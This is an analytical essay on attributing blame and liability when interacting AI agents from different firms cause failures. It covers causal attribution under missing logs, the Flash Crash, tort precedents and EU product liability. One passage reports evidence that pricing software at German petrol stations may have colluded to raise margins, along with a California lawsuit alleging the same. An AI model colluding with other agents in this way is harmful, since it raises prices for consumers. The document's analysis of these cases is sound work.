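Who&When, TraceElephant and the graph method of Liao and colleagues all assume that exactly one agent acts at each step, but some multi-agent systems don't work that way. *BLADE* (2026) includes a system whose agents debate in rounds, and it counts an answer as correct if it identifies the right agent and any turn that agent took in the right round. The freight service received 20 requests a second from three firms whose agents were working at the same time. Investigators could number those requests by arrival, but the "decisive step" would then depend partly on which requests happened to arrive first.

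The benchmarks also assume that all the agents have a single owner. Chen and colleagues could record every input because they ran all the agents. After the freight outage, the retailer has such records only for its own agents. For the others, it has only what the service shares. Its position is closer to the bottom row of the table of records, at 54 and 17 per cent, than to the top row. It may be worse, because many of the other agents' outputs are missing too.

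Re-running the whole outage would require all three firms' agents in the versions they had that morning, the state of the freight service, and a simulated carrier that withdraws its route at the right moment. The wholesaler could still test part of it by restoring its own agent to 9.12, showing it a list in which the retailer's slot does not reappear, and counting how often it starts a new search. About a hundred re-runs, with the original list as a control, would show whether the release of a slot has a large effect on that agent. They would not show how the three agents affected one another over the next few minutes, but they could make one of the two explanations much less plausible. The only outside records the wholesaler would need are the successive versions of the list.

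Withholding the correct answer lowers the agentic method's accuracy on TraceElephant only modestly, from 66 to 59 per cent in identifying the agent and from 30 to 26 per cent in identifying the step. Attribution is harder in a shared environment because the investigator lacks more than the correct answer. Although everyone knows that the freight service stopped, nobody knows which action by which agent counts as a mistake to correct, and that depends on the baseline.

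The assumption of one decisive step is doubtful even within a single team. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that failures often have several plausible attributions, and that models look bad at this task largely because benchmarks accept only one. *Aegis* (2025) instead labels the whole set of faulty agents and the kinds of error each made. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* reports that a replay could verify a decisive step in only 11.1 per cent of failures on the τ-bench benchmark, and that the share ranges from 0 to 87.4 per cent across benchmarks.

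Sometimes no agent is at fault. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) set aside 12 of 100 failed runs because the agents' behaviour had not caused the failure. A method that must always name an agent would have blamed one in each of those 12 runs. Investigators who use such tools should therefore allow "none" and "several" as answers, particularly when the agents belong to different firms and someone will have to pay.

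### Full records and several causes

Financial markets have kept detailed records of automated trading for much longer than anyone has kept traces of AI agents. The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 shows how much investigators can learn from such records. Much of the important activity was in E-Minis, futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index that trade on a single exchange. Investigators could obtain that exchange's record of every trade, including the accounts on both sides.

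The staff of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published a joint report in September 2010 that gives a central role to one large seller. At 2.32 p.m. an investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. It had sold only about 35,000 contracts when the price reached its lowest point at 2.45.

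In *The Flash Crash* (*Journal of Finance*, 2017), Kirilenko, Kyle, Samadi and Tuzun examined records of individual E-Mini trades from that day and the three days before it. They found that the high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading as prices fell. In an earlier version, they concluded that these traders had not triggered the crash, but that their response to the selling had made prices more volatile. This fits the regulators' account fairly well but shifts attention from one firm's program to how the market normally handled a large sale.

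In April 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London whom the 2010 report had not mentioned, with placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel, to push the price down. According to the CFTC, his orders contributed to the imbalance between sellers and buyers that preceded the crash. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to wire fraud and to placing such orders, an offence called spoofing. His plea established that he had deceived the market, but not how much this contributed to the crash on 6 May. He had switched off his trading program about five minutes before the price reached its lowest point.

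These accounts can all be true, since the sell program, the high-frequency traders and Sarao may each have made the crash more likely or deeper. Finding out how much each one contributed would require knowing how thousands of other traders would have behaved without it, and nobody can rerun the market from 2.31 p.m. Better records did matter in one respect, because Sarao never meant his large orders to result in trades, so a list of completed trades would hardly show them.

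The Consolidated Audit Trail, which the SEC ordered in 2012, was meant to fill gaps of this kind. The regulators had needed almost five months to produce their report, partly because each market kept its own records in its own format. The new system collects every order for US-listed shares and options in one place, whether or not it leads to a trade. It tracks each order from its origin through any change, cancellation or transfer between brokers and exchanges, and records the time and a customer identifier. In the terms used for AI agents, it joins interaction data across venues and ties them to a principal. It does not cover futures, so it would not have included the E-Mini sell program or Sarao's orders.

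## What can be concluded when records are lost

The Flash Crash investigators had well-kept records with gaps between them. After an incident among AI agents, one firm's entire log may be missing, or nobody may know how many agents took part. An investigator can still reach a conclusion by considering everything the missing record could have contained and keeping only the findings that hold in every case.

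### One missing log

In the load example, a service fails when its load exceeds 75 units. A sent 50 units and B sent 40, and both logs survive. C's log is missing. The investigator knows only that C's connection could carry at most 60 units, so C sent between 0 and 60. The baseline is again that an agent sends nothing.

| C's load | But-for causes | Part of a cause under Halpern's stricter definition | Shapley values of A, B, C |
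|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 25 | A and B | A and B | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| Above 25, up to 35 | A | A, B and C | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |
| Above 35, up to 60 | none | A, B and C | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

The boundaries depend on which pairs of agents can overload the service. Up to 25 units, C can't overload it with just A or just B, so the failure needs both A and B. Above 25, A and C can also overload it together, and above 35, B and C can too.

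A's share therefore lies between 1/3 and 2/3. As C sends more, the share rises from 1/2 to 2/3 and then falls to 1/3. An investigator who tried only the two extremes, 0 and 60 units, would miss the highest value and report a range of 1/3 to 1/2.

Whatever C sent, A and B were each part of a cause, A's share was at least as large as B's, and C's share was at most 1/3. The investigator cannot tell whether stopping A alone would have saved the service.

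Any probability that A was a but-for cause depends on what is assumed about C's unrecorded load. If every load from 0 to 60 units is equally likely, the probability is 35/60, or 58 per cent. But if C's connection could have carried 75 units, the same reasoning gives 35/75, or 47 per cent, and A was probably not a but-for cause. Nothing about the incident supports assuming that all loads are equally likely. Records of what C usually sent at that hour would be a better basis, if they exist.

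The investigator also needs to know only whether C's load was above 25 and whether it was above 35, not its exact value. If A, B and C were the only senders, the service's total load would be enough to determine this, because it equals 90 plus C's load.

### An agent that nobody listed

Suppose C's log is found and shows 30 units. A is now the only but-for cause, with a Shapley value of 2/3, and the records seem complete. But if an unregistered fourth agent, D, was also sending 6 units, the load without A would have been 76, and the service would still have failed. It would also have failed if any one of the other agents had been absent, so none of the four is a but-for cause. The Shapley values of A, B, C and D become 5/12, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/12.

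D's load reversed the verdict, although it was less than 5 per cent of the total. Any load above 5 units would have had the same effect. The logs from A, B and C were already complete and correct, so improving them would not have revealed the problem.

In this example, adding another sender can stop an agent from being a but-for cause but can never make it one. The finding that B was not a but-for cause therefore holds no matter how many agents are missing from the list, but the finding that A was one could be wrong if the list is incomplete.

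The service's total can also show whether removing A would have prevented the failure, which is true exactly when the total minus A's 50 units is no more than 75. If the service recorded a total of 120 units, A was a but-for cause, regardless of who sent the other 70. The investigator can establish this without knowing how many agents there were. The total does not determine the shares, which depend on how the other agents divided the rest of the load. Still, a simple counter kept by the shared environment's operator may be more useful than another participant's full trace.

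Without such a total, an investigator should state how much unlisted agents could have contributed without changing the verdict. Here, the investigator can conclude that A was a but-for cause provided that unlisted agents sent no more than 5 units between them. That condition will often be hard to check if, as Reid and colleagues expect, organisations' agents increasingly deal with unknown counterparties.

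### Reasoning from earlier failures

When one incident has too few records, the service's history may help estimate the probability of necessity (PN), if the service has failed many times and the hours when a particular agent was present are known. PN expresses the but-for test as a probability. It is the probability that a failure would not have happened without the agent, given that the agent was present and the failure happened.

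Nobody can observe PN directly, because nobody sees the same hour both with and without the agent. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, a paper that first appeared in 2000, worked out what frequencies can reveal about it. Write *x* for the agent's presence, *x*′ for its absence, *y* for a failure and *y*′ for no failure. If nothing that affects failures also affects when the agent is present, then

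[P(*y*|*x*) − P(*y*|*x*′)] / P(*y*|*x*) ≤ PN ≤ min[P(*y*|*x*), P(*y*′|*x*′)] / P(*y*|*x*)

with zero as the lower bound if the left-hand side is negative. Suppose the service fails in 8 per cent of hours with the agent and 2 per cent of hours without it. The lower bound is (0.08 − 0.02)/0.08 = 0.75, and the upper bound is 1.

For example, say there are 8 failures in 100 hours with the agent, and there would have been 2 in the same hours without it. At most 2 of the 8 would have happened anyway, so at least 6 depended on the agent, which gives PN a lower bound of 6/8, or 0.75. If the agent also prevents some failures, for instance by slowing down when the service is busy, some of the 2 would have fallen in hours that had no failure with the agent, so more than 6 of the 8 depended on it. If the agent never prevents a failure, an assumption called monotonicity, PN is exactly 0.75.

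The lower bound exceeds one half whenever failures are more than twice as common with the agent as without it. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often used this doubling as a criterion for responsibility, and that it is a cautious reading of "more probable than not" if the assumption about the agent's presence holds.

Like the but-for test, PN misses redundant causes. If A, B and C overload the service every time and any two of them are enough, the PN of each agent is zero. An investigator can instead calculate PN for a group by comparing hours when all of its members were present with hours when none was. PN is also an average over all failures that occurred with the agent present, so it applies to a particular outage only to the extent that the outage resembled the others.

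### Wrong labels and busy hours

These calculations depend on knowing when the agent was present. The next table shows how errors in the deployment data change the result for an agent that was actually present in half of all hours.

| Records of the agent's presence | Failures in hours logged as "present" | Failures in hours logged as "absent" | Lower bound on PN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8% | 2% | 0.75 |
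| Wrong in a random 20% of hours | 6.8% | 3.2% | 0.53 |
| Missing for half of the agent's hours that ended in failure | 4.2% | 5.8% | 0 |

Random labelling errors mix the two kinds of hour and make their logged rates look more alike. At an error rate of about 22 per cent, the bound falls below one half. An investigator who can measure the error rate can correct for the mixing. If billing records show that one label in five is wrong, a gap of 3.6 percentage points between the two logged rates must come from a true gap of 6 points.

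Recording errors are more dangerous when they depend on whether a failure occurred. In the last row, crashes often destroy the record of which agents were connected, so an agent that causes most of its failures appears to prevent them. Conversely, if staff record which agents were connected only after something breaks, the agent will appear in far too large a share of the failing hours, and the bound will be too high.

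Perfect labels do not help with confounding, which occurs when something else affects both the agent's presence and the failures. Suppose that 800 of the 1,000 hours with the agent were busy, compared with 200 of the 1,000 hours without it. When the agent is absent, the service fails in 6 per cent of busy hours and 1 per cent of quiet ones. The hours without the agent therefore had 12 + 8 = 20 failures, the same 2 per cent as before. But the hours with the agent would have had 48 + 2 = 50 failures even without it. At least 30 of the 80 failures in those hours therefore depended on the agent, which reduces the lower bound from 0.75 to 0.375.

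Tian and Pearl give a general correction:

PN ≥ [P(*y*|*x*) − P(*y*|*x*′)] / P(*y*|*x*) + [P(*y*|*x*′) − P(*y* if the agent were always absent)] / P(*x*, *y*)

The result is exact if the agent never prevents a failure. In the example, the service would fail in 3.5 per cent of all hours if the agent were always absent, and the agent was present and the service failed in 4 per cent of all hours. The formula gives 0.75 + (0.02 − 0.035)/0.04 = 0.375, which is the correct value. Operators could find the 3.5 per cent by recording how busy the service was, or by blocking the agent in randomly chosen hours. Without either of these or an assumption about confounding, historical frequencies are compatible with any PN from 0 to 1.

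An experiment alone can also mislead. Tian and Pearl give the example of an invented lawsuit over a drug. In a trial, 16 of 1,000 people assigned to take the drug died, as did 14 of 1,000 assigned to go without it. On those figures alone, the drug looks responsible for only an eighth of the deaths among users. Outside the trial, 2 of the 1,000 people who chose to take the drug died, as did 28 of the 1,000 who chose not to. Across all 2,000 people, those 28 deaths amount to 14 per 1,000, which is the death rate expected from the trial if nobody took the drug. So none of the users who died would have died without it, and PN is 1. Tian and Pearl admit that the numbers are contrived, but the method is general. Combining a service's history of failures with a short blocking experiment can reveal more than either one alone.

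More records can narrow the range further. *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) derives tighter bounds from other measurements taken in the same studies. For the agent, one such measurement could be how busy each hour was. If 72 of its 80 failures happened in busy hours and 8 in quiet ones, the bound is 1/3 for an outage in a busy hour and 3/4 for one in a quiet hour. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) derives tighter bounds from incomplete knowledge of what influences what, so an engineer who can rule out even one route of influence may help narrow the range.

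### Petrol stations with unknown software

Economists who studied German petrol prices had excellent interaction data but almost no deployment data. German stations have had to report every price change in real time since 2013. Software that learns to set prices became widely available in 2017, but nobody published a list of the stations that used it. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) had to use stations' pricing patterns to infer which ones had adopted it.

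Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the four authors, describe the final method in an article with the same main title. They tracked four markers for each station: the number of price changes a day, the speed of its reactions to competitors, its response to changes in the oil price, and its response to the local weather. They dated the break in each marker to the week where fitting separate "before" and "after" patterns most improved the fit to the data. One marker can change for many reasons, so they counted a station as an adopter only if at least two of its four breaks fell within four weeks of each other. About 20 per cent of stations qualified. Most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017, when the software companies were advertising their new tools. This timing gives the method some support.

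Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect their margins (the difference between retail and wholesale prices). To address this, the researchers used the decisions of brand headquarters. A headquarters that subsidises the software makes adoption more likely at all its stations, whatever the local manager is like. Nobody published these decisions either, so the researchers used the share of a brand's stations that seemed to have adopted as a proxy. The method could still go wrong if a brand changed its pricing policy everywhere when it introduced the software. But such a change should also have raised margins at stations without local competitors, and the researchers found no increase there.

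| Stations compared | Change in margins |
|---|---|
| Adopters overall | up about 15% |
| Adopters with no local competitor | no increase |
| Markets of two or three stations where only some adopted | no increase |
| Markets of two or three stations where all adopted | up almost 40% compared with markets where none did |

Older figures from the same project are still cited. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), for example, quotes increases of 28 per cent for markets with two stations and 9 per cent for markets with competition, from a 2020 working paper. In their next draft, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) used three markers instead of four and classified about 30 per cent of stations as adopters. The list of adopters shrank by about a third between drafts, but the pattern across types of market stayed the same. This is a good reason to trust the pattern more than the classification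 of any particular station.

Margins rose in markets where both stations adopted and stayed the same where only one did. On these estimates, the increase required both adoptions. The two stations are interchangeable in this pattern, so it supports attributing the increase to the pair. It would be wrong to blame the station that adopted second because margins rose only afterwards, for the same reason that arrival order is a poor guide in the load example. The estimates are also averages, and margins in any one town may have risen for other reasons.

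Whether the software colluded is less certain. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* takes the results as strong evidence that it did, and the way prices moved gives some support for this. Once all stations in a market had adopted the software, each became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, which makes cutting prices pointless, but no more likely to follow a rise. In the 2021 draft, margins began to rise only about a year after adoption, which would fit programs that needed time to learn. But the same draft cites theoretical work in which pricing algorithms raise prices without colluding, and Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the companies.

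The most useful missing record is a list of whose software each station uses, which Clark and Ershov call for competition authorities to compile. The price data can't show whether the stations in a market use different programs, which may have learned to avoid competing, or share one program, whose supplier may be coordinating them. The authorities could influence very different things in each case. A repeat of the study would also have to account for a new rule. *Strategic Pricing and Consumer Welfare under One-Sided Price Regulation* (2026) describes this rule, which lets German stations raise prices only once a day, at noon.

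A lawsuit in California starts from the deployment data that the German study lacked. In June 2026, drivers sued the software company Kalibrate and a group of petrol companies that together have more than 1,700 stations, according to WTOP News' *AI is helping gas stations collude to raise California fuel prices* (2026). The drivers allege that the companies gave Kalibrate confidential data and let its software keep prices high. They cite research that found such software raised prices by about 6 cents a gallon on average, and by up to 30 cents where many stations use it. Kalibrate denies the claims, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gas giants use AI to raise prices, lawsuit says* (2026). The suit seeks to represent everyone who has bought petrol at a station using the software since June 2022, so even deciding who belongs to that group requires a list of which stations used it and when.

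### How to state the conclusion

A finding from incomplete records should name the set of agents it covers, give the range of possible results and identify the missing record that would narrow the range most. If C's log is missing from the load example, it could read as follows:

A, B and C together overloaded the service. A and B were each part of the cause, whatever C sent. With sending nothing as the baseline, A's share was between 1/3 and 2/3, B's was between 1/6 and 1/2, and C's was between 0 and 1/3. We could tell from the service's total load whether stopping A alone would have prevented the failure. We assume that no other agent took part.

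The set should contain exactly the agents that the evidence supports. "The agents on the service that morning" is too broad if some of them sent a load that could not have contributed to the incident, and "the agents whose logs we have" is too narrow. The finding should also state how the investigator determined which agents belong to the set, because a signed identifier is much better evidence than a break in pricing behaviour.

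Shares taken from different agents' ranges may not add up to the whole. A's 2/3 and B's 1/2, for example, add up to more than the whole because they come from different cases. If somebody will use the finding to divide a bill, the report should include the full table of cases. It should also not replace A's range with its midpoint, 1/2, because that is A's share only if C sent no more than 25 units.

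An investigator can choose which missing record to look for by working out how much uncertainty each one could leave in the worst case, given its possible contents. The best choice depends on the question. The service's total shows whether stopping A would have prevented the failure, even with unlisted agents present. C's log is better for dividing a bill, but only if the list of agents is complete. A missing record that would leave every result unchanged is not worth a long search, even if its absence looks suspicious.

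If the history of failures is the only evidence and confounding is likely, the range for the probability of necessity (PN) may be 0 to 1, which is too wide to be useful. The investigator should still report that range, because narrowing it would require an assumption that others can reject.

### Simulating what is missing

Investigators can list every case by hand when there are three agents that each act once, but they need a simulation for anything bigger. They build a model of the service and the agents, then run it many times with different values for the missing facts. They discard the runs that contradict the surviving records and apply the causal tests to the rest.

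Suppose C's log is missing, but the service's alarm for loads above 110 units went off and its alarm for loads above 130 did not. If only A, B and C took part, C must have sent more than 20 units and no more than 40. If the simulation draws C's load evenly from 0 to 60, about a third of its runs match the alarms, and A is a but-for cause in 75 per cent of those, up from 58 per cent. A's share still ranges from 1/3 to 2/3, because all three cases remain possible. Unlike the 75 per cent, this range follows from the records without assuming an even draw.

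A simulation is most convincing when it rules out an explanation. In the freight outage, one explanation was that the three agents reacted separately to the withdrawn route. An investigator could test this by simulating agents that ignore one another's slots, trying every plausible search frequency. If the simulated traffic always died down within a minute, but the service's totals showed traffic growing for five minutes, separate reactions would be a poor explanation. If separate reactions and reactions to one another could both produce the observed traffic, the simulation would not show which had happened, even if it looked realistic.

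The main weakness is that agents whose logs are missing have to be simulated. The previous section's re-runs used the real agents, but here C is simulated and its behaviour is a guess. When agents respond to one another, a small mistake in that guess can grow with each exchange. Past behaviour is also an unreliable guide in a changing market. Tian and Pearl similarly note that using their bounds to predict the effect of an action requires the underlying conditions to stay constant. They consider this reasonable for machines and for patients' health, but less so for economic systems, where outside shocks and the influence of agents on one another keep changing.

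Investigators can test a simulation before relying on it. They take incidents with complete records, hide one agent's log, and count how often the simulated range contains the answer found from the full records. A method that misses the answer in a third of these cases should not be used to decide a dispute. The test is fair only if the hidden logs resemble the ones that go missing in practice. They may not, because a log that somebody deleted after the incident probably differs from one chosen at random.

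### When the best-logged agent gets the blame

Investigators find mistakes where they have records to read. Suppose that agents A and B work together and each causes half of their 100 failures. A has a complete log and B has none. Like most agents, A also makes harmless mistakes, and it does so in 40 per cent of the runs where B caused the failure. An investigator who blames A whenever its log contains a mistake will blame it for the 50 failures it caused and for 20 that B caused. The investigator will never blame B and will leave the other 30 failures unexplained.

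The investigator can use the same log more fairly. If no other agent was involved and A's log would show any serious mistake, then B must have caused the 30 failures in which the log shows none. A complete log of one agent can therefore clear that agent and provide evidence about the other. For the remaining 70, the investigator can check how often A makes the same slips in runs that succeed. If a slip is common in successful runs, finding it in a failed run is weak evidence that it caused the failure.

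The Flash Crash may be an example of this bias, because the regulators' 2010 report gave a central role to a seller whose trades were on record and did not mention Sarao's cancelled orders. This does not show that the seller mattered less than the regulators thought.

Investigators can test whether uneven logging has affected their conclusion by reducing every agent's records to the level of the worst-documented one and repeating the analysis. If A is the main suspect when its full reasoning is included, but not when only its outputs are, the difference in logging may explain the verdict. A's reasoning may also contain the decisive evidence, so this result doesn't clear A, but it does show where to look more closely. Simulations need the same scrutiny, because a modeller can represent A in detail from its log while giving B a few simple rules, which leaves the simulated A with more ways to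 go wrong.

The crudest form of the bias is to treat a missing log as proof that an agent did nothing. In the load example, this means setting C's load to zero, which gives A and B half of the responsibility each and C none. If C sent 40 units, its share should have been 1/3, and its principal has gained from losing the log. Firms that notice this will have a reason to keep fewer records. Reporting C's share as 0 to 1/3 avoids clearing C because its log is missing, but it does not determine who should be liable for the uncertain share, which requires a legal presumption about missing evidence.

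## Assigning liability when the cause cannot be proved

Investigators can report a range, but a court has to decide who pays and how much. Under the ordinary English rule, as the UK Supreme Court stated it in *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011), claimants must prove on the balance of probabilities that the damage would not have happened but for the defendant's wrongful conduct. If only one of three agents caused a loss and each is equally likely to have done so, the probability for each is one third, and the claimant loses against all three. Courts have made exceptions to avoid such results, and the best known concern a shotgun pellet, a drug and asbestos.

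### Two hunters

In November 1945 Charles Summers went quail shooting with two other men. A bird flew up, both companions fired in his direction from 75 yards away, and a pellet hit him in the eye. Nobody could tell which gun it came from. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), the Supreme Court of California held both men liable for the whole loss. Both had been negligent, and if lack of proof excused one, it would excuse the other too. The court therefore shifted the burden of proof to the two men, and each had to show that the pellet was not his. It added that defendants are usually far better placed than the victim to offer evidence.

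This last remark applies well to AI agents, because their deployers hold most of the logs. But the rule requires that both hunters were careless and that nobody else could have fired the shot, which an investigator may be unable to establish. In the freight outage, each agent stayed within its agreed limit, so a claimant would first have to show that somebody was careless.

### Two hundred drug makers

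Judith Sindell's mother took DES, a drug sold to prevent miscarriage, while pregnant with her. Sindell alleged that the drug had given her a malignant tumour, but she could not find out which company had made the pills. About 200 companies had made DES from the same formula, and only five were parties to the appeal. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California refused to apply the hunters' rule unchanged, because the company responsible might well not be among the five.

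They voted four to three to adopt liability by market share instead. A claimant must sue the makers of a "substantial share" of the drug that her mother could have taken. Each maker then pays a share of the damages equal to its share of the market, unless it proves that it could not have made the pills her mother took. One company had already left the case by showing that it started making DES only after Sindell was born.

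Over many claims, a company that sold 30 per cent of the pills probably caused about 30 per cent of the injuries, so if the rule makes it pay 30 per cent of every award, its total bill roughly matches the harm it did. The dissenting judge, Frank Richardson, objected that in any single claim a company may have to pay even though it very probably did not cause the injury. He also complained that the majority never said how large a "substantial" share had to be.

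### Employers who added to a risk

Asbestos can cause mesothelioma, a cancer that usually appears decades after exposure. If several employers exposed a worker to asbestos, doctors cannot determine whose asbestos caused the disease. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services Ltd and Others* (2002), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, allowed three such claims. It held that an employer was liable in these cases if it had wrongfully exposed the worker and so materially increased the risk of the disease.

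One of the three workers, Thomas Fox, had worked for the defendant for up to two years in the 1950s and then at the Liverpool docks for more than thirty years. No evidence showed when he had handled asbestos at the docks or who had employed him at the time. His widow could still claim against the one firm whose part was documented, so this rule can work even when much of the evidence corresponding to deployment data is missing.

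Even a small increase in risk can be enough for liability. In *Sienkiewicz*, the defendant had raised a woman's exposure to asbestos by only 18 per cent. If risk rises in proportion to exposure, the chance that the defendant's asbestos caused her disease was 0.18/1.18, or about 15 per cent. The court rejected the defendant's argument that it should be liable only if it had more than doubled her exposure, a criterion that Tian and Pearl found courts often use.

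*Fairchild* left open how much each employer owes. In *Barker v Corus (UK) Ltd* (2006), the House of Lords decided that each owes only a share that matches its contribution to the risk. The judges also confirmed that the exception applies only if the other possible causes worked by the same mechanism. They distinguished an earlier case in which a doctor had negligently allowed a premature baby too much oxygen. The baby's eyes were damaged, but four quite different conditions could also have caused the damage, so the exception did not apply.

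### Which rule fits interacting agents

A court choosing among these rules must first know whether one agent caused the harm and nobody can say which, or whether several caused it together. All three exceptions exist for the first situation. In the second, ordinary law already makes each wrongdoer liable for the whole of an indivisible loss. In *Barker*, Lord Hoffmann quotes another judge's example: four men strike someone one after another, and the shock costs the victim a month's wages. Each attacker owes the full month's wages. If the three freight agents jointly overloaded the service, and their principals were at fault, each principal would likewise be liable for the whole loss.

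Some contributors fit neither situation. In the load example, B was not a but-for cause. *Summers* cites a rule for a force that is sufficient to cause the harm by itself, but B's 40 units were not sufficient. A court could still hold B liable if it accepted that being part of a cause is enough.

*Fairchild* seems the closest fit when the only doubt is which agent caused the harm. Requests from different firms' agents overload a service by the same mechanism, and each firm's traffic adds to the risk. But if the service might equally have failed from a fault in its own database, the claimant is in the same position as the premature baby in *Wilsher*.

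Another difference is that nobody could have known which employer's asbestos started the disease, whereas a log that somebody chose not to keep might have identified the agent. This should make a court more willing to act against whoever failed to keep the log. The Californian court had already done something similar in *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), after a father and son drowned in a hotel pool that had no lifeguard. It shifted the burden of proof to the hotel, partly because a lifeguard would have been a witness.

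Market-share liability fits less well because two agents built on the same model can behave very differently under different instructions, whereas DES was the same substance whoever made it. The rule also relies on averaging over many claims, and a single outage offers only one. It would suit a long series of small incidents involving copies of one agent product, if nobody could tell which deployer's copy was involved each time. Even then, it would require deployment data showing each deployer's share of the running copies. Shares calculated from Moltbook's unreliable register would have been almost meaningless.

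### Who bears the missing 10 per cent

Suppose an outage of a shared service costs a claimant 1 million euros. Deployers X, Y and Z sent 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the agent traffic, a court finds all three at fault, and nobody can find Z. Under joint and several liability, the claimant can demand the whole sum from either X or Y, and whichever pays can recover a contribution from the other. Under several liability, each owes only its own share. The table is based on the assumption that courts divide the loss by traffic.

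| Rule | X pays | Y pays | Claimant bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several | €666,667 | €333,333 | nothing |
| Joint and several, Y insolvent | €1,000,000 | nothing | nothing |
| Shares by traffic | €600,000 | €300,000 | €100,000 |
| Shares by traffic, Y insolvent | €600,000 | nothing | €400,000 |

X and Y therefore bear Z's 10 per cent under joint and several liability, while the claimant bears it under shares by traffic. The difference can be much larger, as it was for Mr Patterson, one of the workers in *Barker*. Two companies, both insolvent and with insolvent insurers, were responsible for 83.22 per cent of his exposure, measured by time. Shares by risk would have left his family with about a sixth of the damages.

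Parliament reversed that result later the same year with the *Compensation Act 2006*, which makes every negligent employer liable for the whole of a mesothelioma claim and lets it seek contributions from the others. The Act does not cover lung cancer. According to the At Work Partnership, the Court of Appeal in 2016 extended *Fairchild* to lung cancer caused by asbestos, but each defendant paid only its portion, so the claimant recovered only part of the damages. California and New York also limit DES makers to their own shares, and New York's highest court accepted that some claimants would not recover everything.

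Lord Hoffmann gives the best argument for choosing between the rules. Joint liability makes the defendants who can be found pay for those who cannot. He thinks this is fair to a defendant who did cause the harm, but unfair to one who only might have. By this reasoning, X and Y should cover Z's part if the causal tests show that they helped overload the service. If the evidence cannot show that either of them did, each should pay only its own share.

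The rules also affect who will look for Z. Under joint and several liability, finding Z would save X €66,667 and Y €33,333, provided that Z can pay. If liability is divided by traffic, finding Z would save them nothing, and they would gain by persuading the court that unlisted agents had sent more than 10 per cent. The 10 per cent figure has to come from the service's record of total traffic. If only X's and Y's logs survive, X appears to have sent two-thirds of the traffic and Y one-third, and together they pay the full million under either rule.

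Traffic is also a poor measure of causal contribution. The next table gives the Shapley values for the same traffic at four capacities, with sending nothing as the baseline.

| Capacity, as a share of that morning's traffic | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 75% | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 65% | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Z's share of the traffic is 10 per cent in every row, but its causal share ranges from zero to a third. A court that divides the loss according to causal share could therefore leave the claimant short by anywhere from zero to €333,333. The only extra figure the court needs is the service's capacity, which it could easily obtain because the operator knows it.

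A common fund could cover the loss instead. The *Mesothelioma Act 2014* set up a payment scheme for sufferers who cannot sue any employer or insurer. The operator of a shared environment could finance a similar fund with a small charge on each request. At the freight service's full capacity of 1.44 million requests a day, a tenth of a cent per request would raise €100,000 in about 70 days.

### The Product Liability Directive

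The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products whether or not they were careless. It expressly counts software as a product, except free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It will apply to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* gives the date as 9 December, but a correction in May 2026 moved it a day earlier.

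If the claimant in the example is a company, the directive probably won't help it. Only natural persons can claim compensation under the directive, and only for death, injury, damage to property they do not use exclusively for professional purposes, and loss of data they do not use professionally. The directive also does not make deployers liable merely for deploying an agent. X would count as a manufacturer if it had developed its agent, put its own name on it or substantially modified it before using it. Otherwise the claim would be against the agent's provider.

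For a person whom interacting agents have injured, the directive eases the problem of proof in several steps:

1. The claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, within proportionate limits and with protection for trade secrets. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form.
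2. If the defendant fails to disclose, the court presumes that the product was defective. It presumes the same if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
3. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind typical for that defect.
4. If proof is still excessively difficult, for instance because of technical complexity, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court presumes it.

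Defendants can rebut all of these presumptions. The definition of a defect also suits interacting agents, because courts must consider the foreseeable effect of other products that people will use with the product in question. An agent that is safe alone but predictably dangerous among other agents could therefore be defective.

With three agents, the presumption of causation could apply to all three providers, since an overload is typical of any agent that sends too many requests. If none of them could rebut it, each would be liable for the whole damage, much like the two hunters. A provider could not avoid liability by showing that a third party contributed to the damage, or limit its liability to the injured person by contract. Under the directive, if the claimant cannot identify a responsible company in the EU, a distributor becomes liable unless it names one, or its own supplier, within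 a month.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for fault-based claims, including claims by companies. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and presume a link between a defendant's fault and what its AI system did. But claimants would still have had to prove that a system's output caused their damage, so the law would have given little help to someone who could not tell which of three agents had caused an outage. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and withdrew it later that year. National law and contracts still govern claims between companies.

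### Making it costly to lose a log

When the claimant has to prove everything, keeping a log increases the damages a firm can expect to pay. Suppose a deployer has a 1 per cent chance each year of involvement in an outage that costs 1 million euros. It thinks its log would show its agent to be the cause in 30 per cent of such cases and clear the agent in the rest, and that there is no other evidence. Excluding storage costs, its expected yearly bill is as follows.

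| Rule | Log kept | No log |
|---|---|---|
| The claimant must prove the cause | €3,000 | nothing |
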